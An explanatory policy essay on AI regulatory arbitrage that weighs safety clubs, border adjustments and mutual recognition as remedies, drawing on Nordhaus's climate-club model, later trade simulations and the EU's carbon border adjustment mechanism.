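# Club and border-adjustment designs against AI regulatory arbitrage

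## AI regulatory arbitrage and the trade measures proposed against it

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or structuring an activity so that it falls under weaker rules. In artificial intelligence, the concern is mostly about the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government can legislate only for its own territory and market, so when some countries adopt demanding safety rules and others do not, a developer may be able to avoid the stricter rules by working from another country. Some researchers and officials want to remove that advantage through trade. Strict countries would reserve advanced chips, AI models or access to their markets for countries with comparable safety rules, or they would charge imports for the safety costs that foreign producers avoided. Many of these ideas come from climate policy, where countries that put a price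 on carbon face a similar problem with countries that do not.

Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University in March 2026, compares AI regulatory arbitrage to merchants avoiding a king's tax by unloading in another ruler's harbour. Developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might similarly move their code and computation elsewhere. Marwala offers no data on how often this happens.

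Suppose a strict country and a lax country are of similar size. The strict country has an affirmative safety requirement, under which a developer must show the regulator that a frontier model is safe before training it there, and the lax country has no such rule. The developer can rent a data centre in either country and sell in both. Meeting the requirement would cost $200 million and take eight months (invented figures), so the developer trains in the lax country. Because a trained model is a file, the developer can then offer it to customers in the strict country almost at once. Gary Wojtaszek, a director at the data-centre operator GDS Holdings, similarly told Asia Times that US chip controls limit where chips go but not where trained models go.

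A country with strict AI rules faces two possible losses. One is leakage, the shift of a regulated activity to places without the regulation. Data centres, engineers and tax revenue leave, and the regulator can no longer see what happens in training runs. The other is the loss of customers to foreign rivals, which can happen even if no firm moves. For example, a firm that complies might release its model eight months late and at an extra cost of $200 million, and lose its customers to a rival that has always worked in a country with laxer rules. A remedy for one loss may not address the other. If the strict country banned its firms from training abroad, it would stop the leakage but leave those firms just as exposed to foreign rivals.

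ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) focuses on lost sales. ITIF, a US think tank on technology policy, complains that Western firms divert engineers and capital into compliance while Chinese competitors carry "no comparable burden at home". Much of the complaint concerns the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The claim about China looks too strong, since *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) mentions that the Chinese search company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for roughly six months while regulators finished a mandatory security assessment. Governments still take the argument seriously. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying and delaying some of its digital and AI rules to protect competitiveness. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) criticises this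 step as a loss of credibility with no gain in scale or capital.

Researchers disagree about the extent to which developers would move. According to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, Alibaba and ByteDance train their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres that they lease from non-Chinese owners, and such training grew after the US government moved in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. These cases show that moving training is practical, but the firms went abroad for chips that US rules denied them, so they don't show whether a safety requirement would be reason enough to move. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies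 probably can't leave the US* argues that the president can use export controls to stop the leading US companies' chips from leaving, and that most of those chips probably sit in US data centres. He can also block the necessary transactions under emergency powers, without Congress. The argument has little data behind it, and it concerns a company that wants to escape US power altogether, whereas the developer in the example only needs to rent machines abroad for a few months. Some rules even bring computing into a country. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, found that more data centres opened in countries after they tightened their rules on sending personal data abroad. The estimate for all countries together is imprecise, though, and the effect is statistically significant only in groups such as the larger economies. Data-transfer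 rules also give firms a direct reason to compute locally, which a safety requirement does not.

The threat of relocation can affect regulation even if no company moves. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will take AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists this warning among the doubtful assumptions behind the case for sacrificing safety rules. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have already tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation.

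### Why each state would rather the others regulated

Leakage also defeats the purpose of the rule, because a disaster caused by a model trained without any safety check may well reach the strict country too. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe safety as a public good, like a stable climate. No country can be excluded from the benefit, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride on the safety that others provide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same observation about dangerous capabilities, that countries gain when others restrict them and would still like to keep their own lead.

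The table below illustrates the incentive with invented numbers. Suppose a country that adopts a safety requirement loses 3 units to delay and compliance. Each requirement also lowers the shared risk, a benefit worth 2 units to each country. If only one country has a requirement, activity worth 1 unit moves from that country to the other. The first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is country B's.

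| | B has a safety requirement | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| **A has a safety requirement** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A has none** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B regulates, A gets 3 by not regulating and 1 by regulating. If B does not regulate, A gets 0 by not regulating and −2 by regulating. A does better by not regulating in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both regulated.

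Whether countries actually face this dilemma depends on the value of safety. Let *b* be what one country's safety requirement is worth to each country. Both countries do better if both regulate than if neither does when 2*b* exceeds the cost of 3, so when *b* is above 1.5. A country gains by regulating alone only when *b* is above 4, which is the cost of 3 plus the 1 unit of activity that the requirement drives away. The dilemma therefore exists when *b* is between 1.5 and 4. Above 4, each country would regulate whatever the other did, and nobody would need a trade measure.

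Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gets the same three ranges for a different choice, whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. At *r* = 1/4 both are better off if both start, at 3/4 they face a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3/2 neither would start. He then drops the assumption that the risks add up. If one reckless project is as dangerous as two, then at *r* = 3/2 each player does best to match its rival, starting if the rival has started and holding back otherwise. Applied to safety rules, this means each country would keep its requirement if it trusted the other to do the same, so inspections might do more good than penalties.

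*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two rival powers that either race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance) or pause. If both consider losing control of it harmful enough, both pause out of self-interest. If neither does, both race. The model also has a range where the outcome depends on trust, and another where the leading power pauses and the trailing one races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake, which is a problem for any strict country with a technological lead. The exact boundaries depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing none.

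At least one government is openly using the promise of lax AI regulation to attract companies. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised to keep AI "unregulated" and invited the world's technology firms to set up there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). His plan also includes a new legal form, the "non-human corporation", which would be run by AI agents or robots. That part needs approval from a divided Congress, as the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* points out.

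### Clubs, border adjustments and recognition

Safety alone gives states little incentive to regulate, since outsiders benefit from it anyway. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods, such as a satellite network, which a group can close to outsiders although one member's use takes nothing from another's. An AI safety club combines the two. Its member states keep agreed AI safety rules and reserve some benefit for one another, which may be advanced chips, AI models, or the right to sell in members' markets. Members withhold this benefit from every firm in a non-member state, however careful the firm is, until the state's government adopts the club's rules and the members accept that it enforces them. In the table above, a penalty worth more than 2 units to a country that stays lax while the other regulates would make joining the better choice. William Nordhaus's climate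 club model works out this kind of condition in full.

Governments can withhold models as well as chips. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic, a US developer, to pull its Fable model and the restricted-access version of its Mythos model, as GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records. The United States imposed those controls for national security reasons and did not act as part of a club.

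"Club" can also mean a much looser arrangement. In *The Form and Substance of International Cooperation on Border Carbon Adjustments* (2022), Mehling, van Asselt and colleagues use three categories from Robert Falkner and two co-authors. In a normative club, like-minded states commit to common goals. In a bargaining club, major powers negotiate targets and policies in a smaller group. A transformational club sets legally binding rules and backs them with club goods and sanctions. Only a transformational club changes what a state loses by staying lax, so only it bears directly on arbitrage. Governments find the other two easier. The G7's statement of June 2022 promised an "open and cooperative" climate club and did not specifically mention border charges. The United States and the EU had proposed going further in October 2021, when they opened talks on a steel and aluminium arrangement that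 would restrict market access for outsiders with carbon-intensive production. Mehling and colleagues expect such cooperation to begin as a normative club and perhaps become a transformational one. They also describe a closed club, which admits only its founders because of old ties or shared values. Outsiders cannot gain entry to a closed club by improving their rules, so it gives them no reason to try.

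A border adjustment is a charge or condition on imported products meant to match the cost that domestic rules put on domestic producers. The importer must pay the difference or show that the product already bore the cost. For example, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism taxes the emissions embedded in imports. Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026), in *A voluntary pollution fee on exports*, propose that US exporters pay a carbon fee at home, so that the US government collects the money that would otherwise go to Europe. An AI version would charge a foreign developer for the safety work it skipped, or require the same evidence of safety before letting the model in. This would remove the gain from training in a country with lax rules to sell in one with strict rules. It would also protect the strict country's firms in their home market, but developers in the lax country would still undercut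 them in third countries.

Under recognition of foreign rules, a country with strict AI rules accepts tests or approvals from a foreign safety regime in place of its own. Firms from the foreign country can then enter its market without going through the whole domestic procedure. The strict country must first find the regimes comparable, meaning that the foreign one achieves enough of what its own does, which is hard to judge while AI laws differ as much as they do today. The finding can be one-sided, like the adequacy decisions by which the EU clears other countries to receive personal data, or mutual, with each state accepting the other's tests, certificates or rules. Marwala favours mutual recognition of core safety standards, together with "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained and tested a model. Recognition has no effect unless there is a procedure to skip,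 so it combines naturally with the other two instruments, as the way out of a charge or an exclusion.

### Laws that reach any firm selling in the country

Countries can also use a simpler tool, a law that applies to every firm that sells there, wherever the firm operates. The EU's AI Act is one such law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites commentators who see the Act's reach over foreign developers as an attempt to stop firms from avoiding regulation by relocating. Under such a law, the developer in the example may still train in the lax country but must satisfy the strict country's regulator before selling there.

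Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a sequence of moves between governments and firms. The government regulates, and firms comply or evade. The government then either extends its enforcement to conduct abroad or tolerates the evasion, and firms that find the process too costly leave the market. If the market is large enough, firms may prefer to build to its standard everywhere, as Apple did with the USB-C chargers that the EU required. This "Brussels effect" would spread strict rules without a club, but Lancieri and colleagues think it unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the effect with a more modest view in which the AI Act is one approach among several.

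Firms have sometimes responded to strict regulation by delaying or withholding products. GovAI examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. The Act had little time to affect releases, because its provisions on general-purpose models came into force only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the data end. The companies delayed or withheld no public releases in the first five months of 2026. The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and it measures when firms release models, which is weak evidence of where they train them.

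A law of this kind binds a firm only for what it sells in that country. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, or sells it only elsewhere, the law may not apply. This gap is widest for requirements that apply before training, because the regulator first sees the model at the point of sale, after that stage has passed. The lax country's government also has little reason to change its rules as long as its firms can comply individually.

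A club puts pressure on the governments of non-member countries, but the pressure is clumsy because it also hurts firms that have done nothing wrong. A developer that voluntarily meets all the club's safety standards still cannot get the chips the club withholds until its government joins. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the tension between arbitrage and fragmentation to push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, though he also expects the high stakes to pull them towards isolation.

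## The climate club: Nordhaus's model and its tests

The best-known design for a club with trade penalties comes from climate economics. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, first calculated the carbon price a country would choose if it considered only its own interest. That price is the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by the country's share of that damage. If a tonne does $25 of damage and the country bears a tenth of it, it charges $2.50. Ten countries of equal size that all did this would together cut emissions by a tenth of the amount that would be best for the world. With the real distribution of country sizes, the figure is about 12 per cent.

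Voluntary agreements improve on this only a little. Two countries can gain by agreeing on a price that covers the damage to both. But as more countries join, the group's best price rises further above what each member would choose alone, and each gains more by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts. Nordhaus found that only groups of two or three are stable when countries are identical. Ten such countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

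### The proposal and the model

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, which each can reach through a tax or tradable permits. To get other countries to join, members also charge the same percentage tariff, perhaps 2 per cent, on everything they import from non-members. He considered duties based on the carbon content of each product instead, but thought they would be complicated and would cover too little. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a duty on carbon content would barely affect its coal plants.

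A small tariff also benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers. In Nordhaus's model, an extra US tariff of 1 per cent on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 per cent and lowers China's by 0.018 per cent. Most sanctions, by contrast, hurt the sender as well as the target, so governments are reluctant to carry them out.

The model divides the world into 15 regions, from the United States, the EU and China to groupings such as tropical Africa, and uses data for 2011. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent, giving 44 possible clubs. In each case he set the club's price equal to the assumed worldwide damage per tonne. An algorithm started with some set of members, picked a random group of regions to switch sides, and kept the change if every region in that group gained. It repeated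 this until it found no group whose members would all gain by switching. A club that survives this test can withstand several regions leaving together as well as one leaving alone.

| Club's carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all regions join | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 9 of 15 regions at a 1% tariff; all from about 2 to 3% |
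| $50 | 36% | About 3 regions at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 regions at 9%; still incomplete at 10% |

No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. At medium tariffs, the $100 club did worse than the $50 club and even produced a lower average carbon price worldwide. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and with so few members the tariff fell on little trade. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the clubs that had a penalty, the EU in 83 per cent, the United States in 70 per cent and China in 63 per cent. India (53 per cent) and South Africa (45 per cent) joined least often. South Africa's economy is so carbon-intensive that it loses whether it cuts emissions or pays the tariff.

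### When a state joins

Under the participation condition, a state joins the club if *C* − *B* < *P*, where *C* is the cost to the state of adopting the club's rules, *B* is the benefit it gets from its own compliance, and *P* is what it loses by staying outside, including any gains that only members receive.

Nordhaus estimates each term for the United States, assuming a club price of $25, a tariff of 4 per cent, and membership by all other high-income countries. Joining raises US yearly spending on emission cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion, so *C* is $11.6 billion. It also raises the climate damage the country avoids from $7.3 billion to $10.7 billion, so *B* is $3.4 billion, and the net cost of joining before tariffs is $8.2 billion. By joining, the United States would avoid losing $15.6 billion to the members' tariffs and would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries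 still outside, so *P* is $52.3 billion. The United States joins because *P* exceeds the net cost by $44.1 billion.

About 70 per cent of that *P* is money taken from outsiders, and it disappears once everyone has joined. The club then depends on each country's fear of being the only one left out. With a 2 per cent tariff and every other region inside, Nordhaus put the US loss from staying out at $10 billion, not much more than $8.2 billion.

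His simplified equations also show why clubs with a high carbon price fail. In them, *C* − *B* = *K*(1 − *θ*)², where *K* is the yearly cost of applying the club's full price and *θ* is the share of the worldwide damage that falls on the country itself. Doubling the price quadruples *K*, because each further cut in emissions costs more than the one before. The US net cost would rise from about $8 billion at $25 to about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100, while the loss from a given tariff would stay the same.

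The same condition applies to an AI safety club. Suppose that its members require developers to show that frontier models are safe, and that they refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members. The table gives invented figures for three hypothetical states, in billions of dollars a year.

| | *C* | *B* | *C* − *B* | *P* | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open economy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | Yes |
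| Middle power | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Large state with its own chips | 60 | 20 | 40 | 15 | No |

The small open economy has hardly any frontier developers to regulate and buys all its chips abroad, so joining is an easy choice. The middle power has a few developers of its own, and its decision depends on who else has joined. If an important chip producer stayed outside the club and kept selling, the middle power's *P* might fall from 6 to 3, and the middle power would stay out too. The large state would lose the most from the rules and, because it can make its own chips, the least from exclusion. To bring it in, the club would have to find some other penalty worth more than $40 billion, or ask less of it.

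### Clubs compared with border taxes

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, compared Nordhaus's club with carbon border taxes in a single model of world trade, with 19 regions, 18 industries and data for 2014. Under their assumption that emissions cause $156 of damage per tonne, an ideal worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41 per cent.

The border taxes reduced emissions very little. If each country set the domestic carbon tax that suited it best, global emissions fell by 5.4 per cent. Adding the best possible border taxes cut what remained by another 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of the further reduction that full cooperation would bring. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons. First, a border tax based on the average emissions of a foreign industry gives no single firm an incentive to become cleaner. The EU's charge uses the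 firm's own emissions where possible, so this objection may not fully apply to it. Second, more than 80 per cent of emissions from production come from industries that trade little of their output. Third, when border taxes reduce the demand for fuel, its price falls, and countries without a carbon tax burn more of it.

The club did far better, although Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, unlike Nordhaus, let outsiders retaliate with their own trade taxes. The founding members commit first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. For each set of founders, the table shows the highest carbon price at which every country still joined.

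| Founding members | Highest carbon price per tonne | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The club expands in stages. With the EU and the United States as founders, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with one or both. Their membership makes it costlier for others to stay out. China joins late, and Australia and India come last. Once every country has joined, none pays a penalty.

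These penalties are much larger than Nordhaus's. Each member imposes the trade taxes that serve it best, with a median of around 17 per cent, whereas Nordhaus stopped at 10 per cent because he thought higher tariffs would strain the trading system. The larger penalties probably explain some of the difference between the prices the two models can sustain.

A club's penalty also pushes governments to change their domestic laws, which cover power stations and buildings as well as traded goods. Domestic AI safety laws would likewise cover models that developers keep for their own use, which a border charge would miss.

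### Clubs whose members have different duties

Ferguson, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Carbon Taxes, Carbon Border Adjustments, and the World Trade Organization*, asked whether countries could cooperate without punitive tariffs, and so respect existing trade agreements. They assumed that emissions do $51 of damage per tonne. In their model, an ideal worldwide tax at about that rate cut emissions by 50 per cent. They then required that no country end up worse off than it would be with no carbon policy anywhere. If all countries had to set the same tax rate and none could compensate another, the best rate was only about $30, and emissions fell by 38 per cent. If each country could have its own rate, between $37 and $58, emissions fell by almost 50 per cent.

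In a harder test, one country could leave and still benefit from the others' emissions cuts. No uniform tax then worked without payments between countries. Individual rates did, but some countries got a large discount. Indonesia would pay $8 a tonne when the club average was $56, and China $27 when the average was $61. The United States would pay close to the average. Global emissions still fell by 47 to 50 per cent. However, Ferguson and colleagues tested one potential leaver at a time. Nordhaus's test was stronger because groups of regions could change sides together.

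Nordhaus would probably object to the bargaining itself. In his example, three countries share a gain of 300 units, and any two of them can make a deal. An equal split of 100 each does not last, because two countries can agree on 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another deal between two countries can undo that one in the same way. He thinks the individual emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, suffered from this problem. A single carbon price leaves countries much less to bargain over.

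Other economists have proposed compromises. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) models a club whose second tier of countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU, which set their price at 60 per cent of the worldwide damage from emissions. Emission cuts are four and a half times those that countries would make without coordination. In *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026) would tie market access to carbon pricing within existing trade agreements. Their plan includes a fund that shares out the revenue from border taxes. Lashkaripour's page *Climate Clubs and Carbon Border Adjustments* reports a resulting carbon price of about $119 and an emission cut of roughly half.

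Bourany (2025), in *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, describes a trade-off that all these designs face, between a small club with deep cuts and a larger club with a lower tax. In all the models, penalties or concessions achieve much more than border taxes alone, but the amounts differ. With every country taking part and a carbon price of roughly $50, emissions fall by 36 per cent in Nordhaus's model, 19 per cent in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's, and 50 per cent in Ferguson and colleagues' model, which also counts emissions from farming. An estimate for an AI club would be much less reliable, because nobody has comparable data on what safety rules cost.

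### Politics and the record of real clubs

Every government in these models acts on its calculated national gain. Nordhaus acknowledges that he left out partisan, ideological and short-sighted behaviour. The omission matters most for countries whose decisions are most political. In the simulation with the EU and the United States as founders, Russia joins in the second round because its trade with the members makes joining profitable. The trade data are from 2014, and it is hard to imagine Russia joining on those grounds after 2022.

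Nordhaus also assumed that trade law would allow his tariff. It would conflict with current trade treaties, so he proposed "climate amendments" that would permit it and forbid retaliation. He wanted governments to reserve such an exception for especially grave threats. He described his results as an extended example, not a specific proposal, and warned of the dangers to the open trading system.

Actual climate clubs have not used penalties. Nordhaus treats the Kyoto Protocol as one such club. When he started his model with the countries that originally had binding Kyoto targets and set the tariff at zero, every simulation ended with no club. The United States helped design the treaty but never ratified it. The G7 climate club, which opened in December 2023 after the leaders' statement of 2022, sets no common carbon price and puts no tariff on outsiders. It can spread technical standards and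 advice, but it gives reluctant governments no new incentive to act.

The evidence that penalties would work therefore comes mostly from simulations. Nordhaus adds one piece of historical evidence, economist Scott Barrett's review of existing treaties. It found that very few had led countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and that those that did included penalties from outside the treaty's subject, such as trade restrictions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the treaties with penalties may have been easier cases to begin with.

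### Carrying the model over to AI safety

A carbon price is a single number that members can compare and that each country can meet by whatever method it likes. Members still disagree about the right level. When the worldwide damage was $25 a tonne, the price that suited each region best ranged from $9 for South Africa to $40 for the Middle East. A safety regime has many parts, including which models it covers, what tests developers must run, how they protect a model from theft, and who can stop a release. Each state would want strict rules where its own developers already comply and loose ones elsewhere, so an AI safety club would invite the kind of bargaining that Nordhaus wanted to avoid. A threshold for the computing power used in training would give negotiators a single number, but it would settle only which models the rules cover.

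Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, proposes a club without a common carbon price. Members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050, with goals every five years, and could use any kind of regulation consistent with trade law. This is closer to what an AI club could manage, since its members could agree on results and choose their own methods. But they would have to judge whether each member's plan was good enough, which is harder than checking a tax rate. They would also have no measure of a model's safety comparable to emissions data.

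AI safety rules have one advantage over emission cuts. Most of the benefit of a country's emission cuts goes to foreigners, but a safety rule also protects local users from faulty or easily misused models, which makes *B* larger. Nordhaus's formula gives a net cost of 0.81*K* for a country that keeps a tenth of the benefit and 0.25*K* for one that keeps half, so a penalty less than a third as large would be enough for the second country. The formula assumes that costs rise as they do for carbon, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI, but the direction should. The home benefit is probably smallest for rules against worldwide catastrophe, which are the ones a club would most want.

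The penalty is weaker, however, if the club relies on chips, because a tariff can bring income to the country that charges it, while refusing to sell chips means losing sales. Members would be constantly tempted to make exceptions, especially for large customers. They could use Nordhaus's uniform tariff instead, but that would require the same change to trade law.

Climate and AI clubs differ most when participation is high but incomplete. Emissions add up, so a club that includes most of the world's emitters solves most of the problem. But a single careless developer might be enough to cause an AI disaster. As an invented example, suppose that each of 15 states independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe within a decade, and that adopting the club's rules removes a state's risk completely. The total risk is 79 per cent if no state joins and 19 per cent if 13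 join, so the two outsiders, 13 per cent of the states, leave about a quarter of the original risk.

In the example, the first state to join lowers the risk by only about 2 percentage points, because the other 14 could still cause the catastrophe. The last state lowers it by 10. Each state therefore gains more from joining as the club grows, so the last members may need a smaller penalty than the first. This fits Conitzer's result that states may do best to match each other when one reckless project is as dangerous as two. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, but he expected one to cause trouble for climate clubs, because many combinations of countries could keep emissions below the limit. A club might then survive one departure and still be unstable when several countries come and go.

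But it is wrong to assume equal risks for frontier AI, because only a few states have developers that can train the most capable models. If one state accounts for most of the danger, the club would achieve little even if the other 14 all joined. That state is likely to resemble the large state with its own chips in the table above, and China is the obvious candidate if the United States and its allies found the club. Ferguson and colleagues would offer it lighter obligations. That works for carbon, because a tonne that China does not cut can be cut somewhere else. If a club let the most capable outsider skip half of the safety tests, stricter testing in other countries would not make up for it.

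## The EU carbon border adjustment, and whether an AI charge could copy it

A country or bloc can introduce a border adjustment without first negotiating a club, as the EU has done for carbon. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign producers release in making cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers only had to report these emissions from October 2023 to the end of 2025. The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026.

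### How the charge works

Factories in the EU need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they trade these allowances in the EU's Emissions Trading System. An importer must hand over one certificate for each tonne of embedded emissions, which are the emissions from making a product until it leaves the factory. A certificate costs the average auction price of an allowance, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. The price for the second quarter of 2026 was €75.28. It rose to €82.32 for the third quarter, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*.

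The trading system counts the emissions of a whole plant. The Commission has no authority over plants abroad, so it devised a method for assigning emissions to each tonne of a product, and independent verifiers must check the result. An importer without verified figures uses the Commission's default value for that product and country. For steel, the Commission adds a mark-up to the default of 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028. *CBAM certificates and price*, on Luxembourg's environment portal, describes the mark-up as a way to encourage the use of real figures.

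The importer does not pay for all the emissions. The EU still gives its own heavy industry many allowances free, and charging imports in full would favour EU producers. Importers therefore deduct an amount based on a benchmark for the product. The EU is phasing out the free allowances, and the deduction shrinks with them. It is 97.5 per cent of the benchmark in 2026, 51.5 per cent in 2030 and zero from 2034, according to GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*, a consultancy's guide. Importers can also subtract any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. McCloskey's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (2025) gives the formula in words, and in symbols the charge on a tonne of product is

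charge = (*E* − *f* × *k* × *B*) × *p* − *H*

where *E* is the embedded emissions, *B* is the benchmark, *f* is the share of the benchmark that importers may still deduct, *p* is the certificate price and *H* is the carbon price paid at home. The factor *k* reduces all free allowances equally when industry qualifies for more than the EU has available.

Consider the charge on a tonne of hot-rolled steel from India that arrives in the third quarter of 2026 without verified data. GreenSutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?* gives the default emissions as 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide before the mark-up. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets the benchmark at 1.370 tonnes for steel from a blast furnace, the production route that the Commission has assigned to most countries. The example assumes that India is one of them and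 that *k* stays at 1, its value from 2021 to 2025.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default emissions with mark-up | 4.28 × 1.10 | 4.708 t |
| Deduction for free allowances | 0.975 × 1 × 1.370 | 1.336 t |
| Emissions to pay for | 4.708 − 1.336 | 3.372 t |
| Charge | 3.372 × €82.32 | €278 |

If the mill could prove it emitted only 2.2 tonnes (an invented figure) and the deduction stayed the same, the charge would fall to €71. If India taxed the 3.372 tonnes at €20 each, the importer would owe the EU €210 and India would collect the other €67. Under the 2034 rules, with a 30 per cent mark-up and no deduction, the original charge would be €458 at the same certificate price.

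### The mechanism in late 2026

No importer has paid the charge yet, because certificates go on sale in February 2027. Importers must hand in the first ones, for 2026 imports, by 30 September 2027. Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) first release of CBAM certificate price* puts the penalty for missing certificates at €100 per tonne of emissions. Anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year is exempt. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), a review of the reporting phase, estimates that this exempts about 90 per cent of importers while the charge still covers 99 per cent of the emissions.

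The EU is also widening the charge. On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products from 2028, mostly industrial goods that consist largely of steel or aluminium. Without the extension, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by doing minor processing outside the EU and shipping the finished part. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The deal also gives the Commission more power against resource shuffling, in which an exporter sends its cleanest goods to the EU and sells the rest elsewhere, so that total emissions stay the same. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the text.

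ITIF's *Unworkable Solution* argued in 2021 that such a system would be "virtually impossible to administer with anything resembling precision". It noted that making a tonne of steel can release from 500 to 2,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, depending on the plant and its power supply. The results so far are better than ITIF expected. Importers gave actual emissions for 8 per cent of entries at the end of 2023 and for 53 per cent by the second quarter of 2025. For consignments over 1,000 tonnes, the share has been at least 90 per cent since the third quarter of 2024. A rule change probably explains much of the rise, since the Commission stopped accepting default values after the first three quarters and the big jump came in the fourth. No one knows yet how accurate the figures are, because verification is only now starting.

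### What other governments did

The Commission calls CBAM a "catalyst" for carbon pricing. It counts some 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28 per cent of global emissions in 2025, and says the number has grown since the mechanism began. It reasons that a government facing the charge would rather collect the money itself, as India would collect €67 in the example. But the Commission is judging its own policy, and many of these systems predate CBAM. Governments also adopt carbon prices for domestic reasons, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the EU's charge.

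Türkiye is a more persuasive case. By weight, it supplied about 12 per cent of the covered goods that the EU imported between late 2023 and mid-2025, second only to Ukraine. Clausing and Wolfram, in *Carbon Border Adjustments, Climate Clubs, and Subsidy Races When Climate Policies Vary*, quote a Turkish deputy environment minister who in 2021 called the planned mechanism "a very big threat" because 48 per cent of Turkish exports went to the EU. He promised a climate law with a carbon price and gave avoiding the charge as the reason, though this was a promise made two years before CBAM's reporting phase began.

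The UK, which already priced carbon, will start its own version of CBAM on 1 January 2027, covering the same sectors except electricity. The indicative rates it published in October 2026 are well below the EU's costs (Silva 2026, *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*). Australia, Brazil, Canada and Taiwan have said they are considering similar measures. CBAM has probably had some influence on all of them, but a country that protects its industry at the border hasn't necessarily raised its own carbon price.

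Developing countries complained at UN climate conferences that the mechanism does not exempt their products, and Russia took a complaint to the World Trade Organization. The Commission replies that its modelling shows only minor effects on poorer exporters. The exemptions the EU has agreed to so far mostly serve its own interests, covering small importers, certain goods for its outermost regions, and emergencies that severely harm its internal market. Renewable Matter's *CBAM* reported that the Parliament was still resisting the emergency clause in September 2026, but the December deal includes one.

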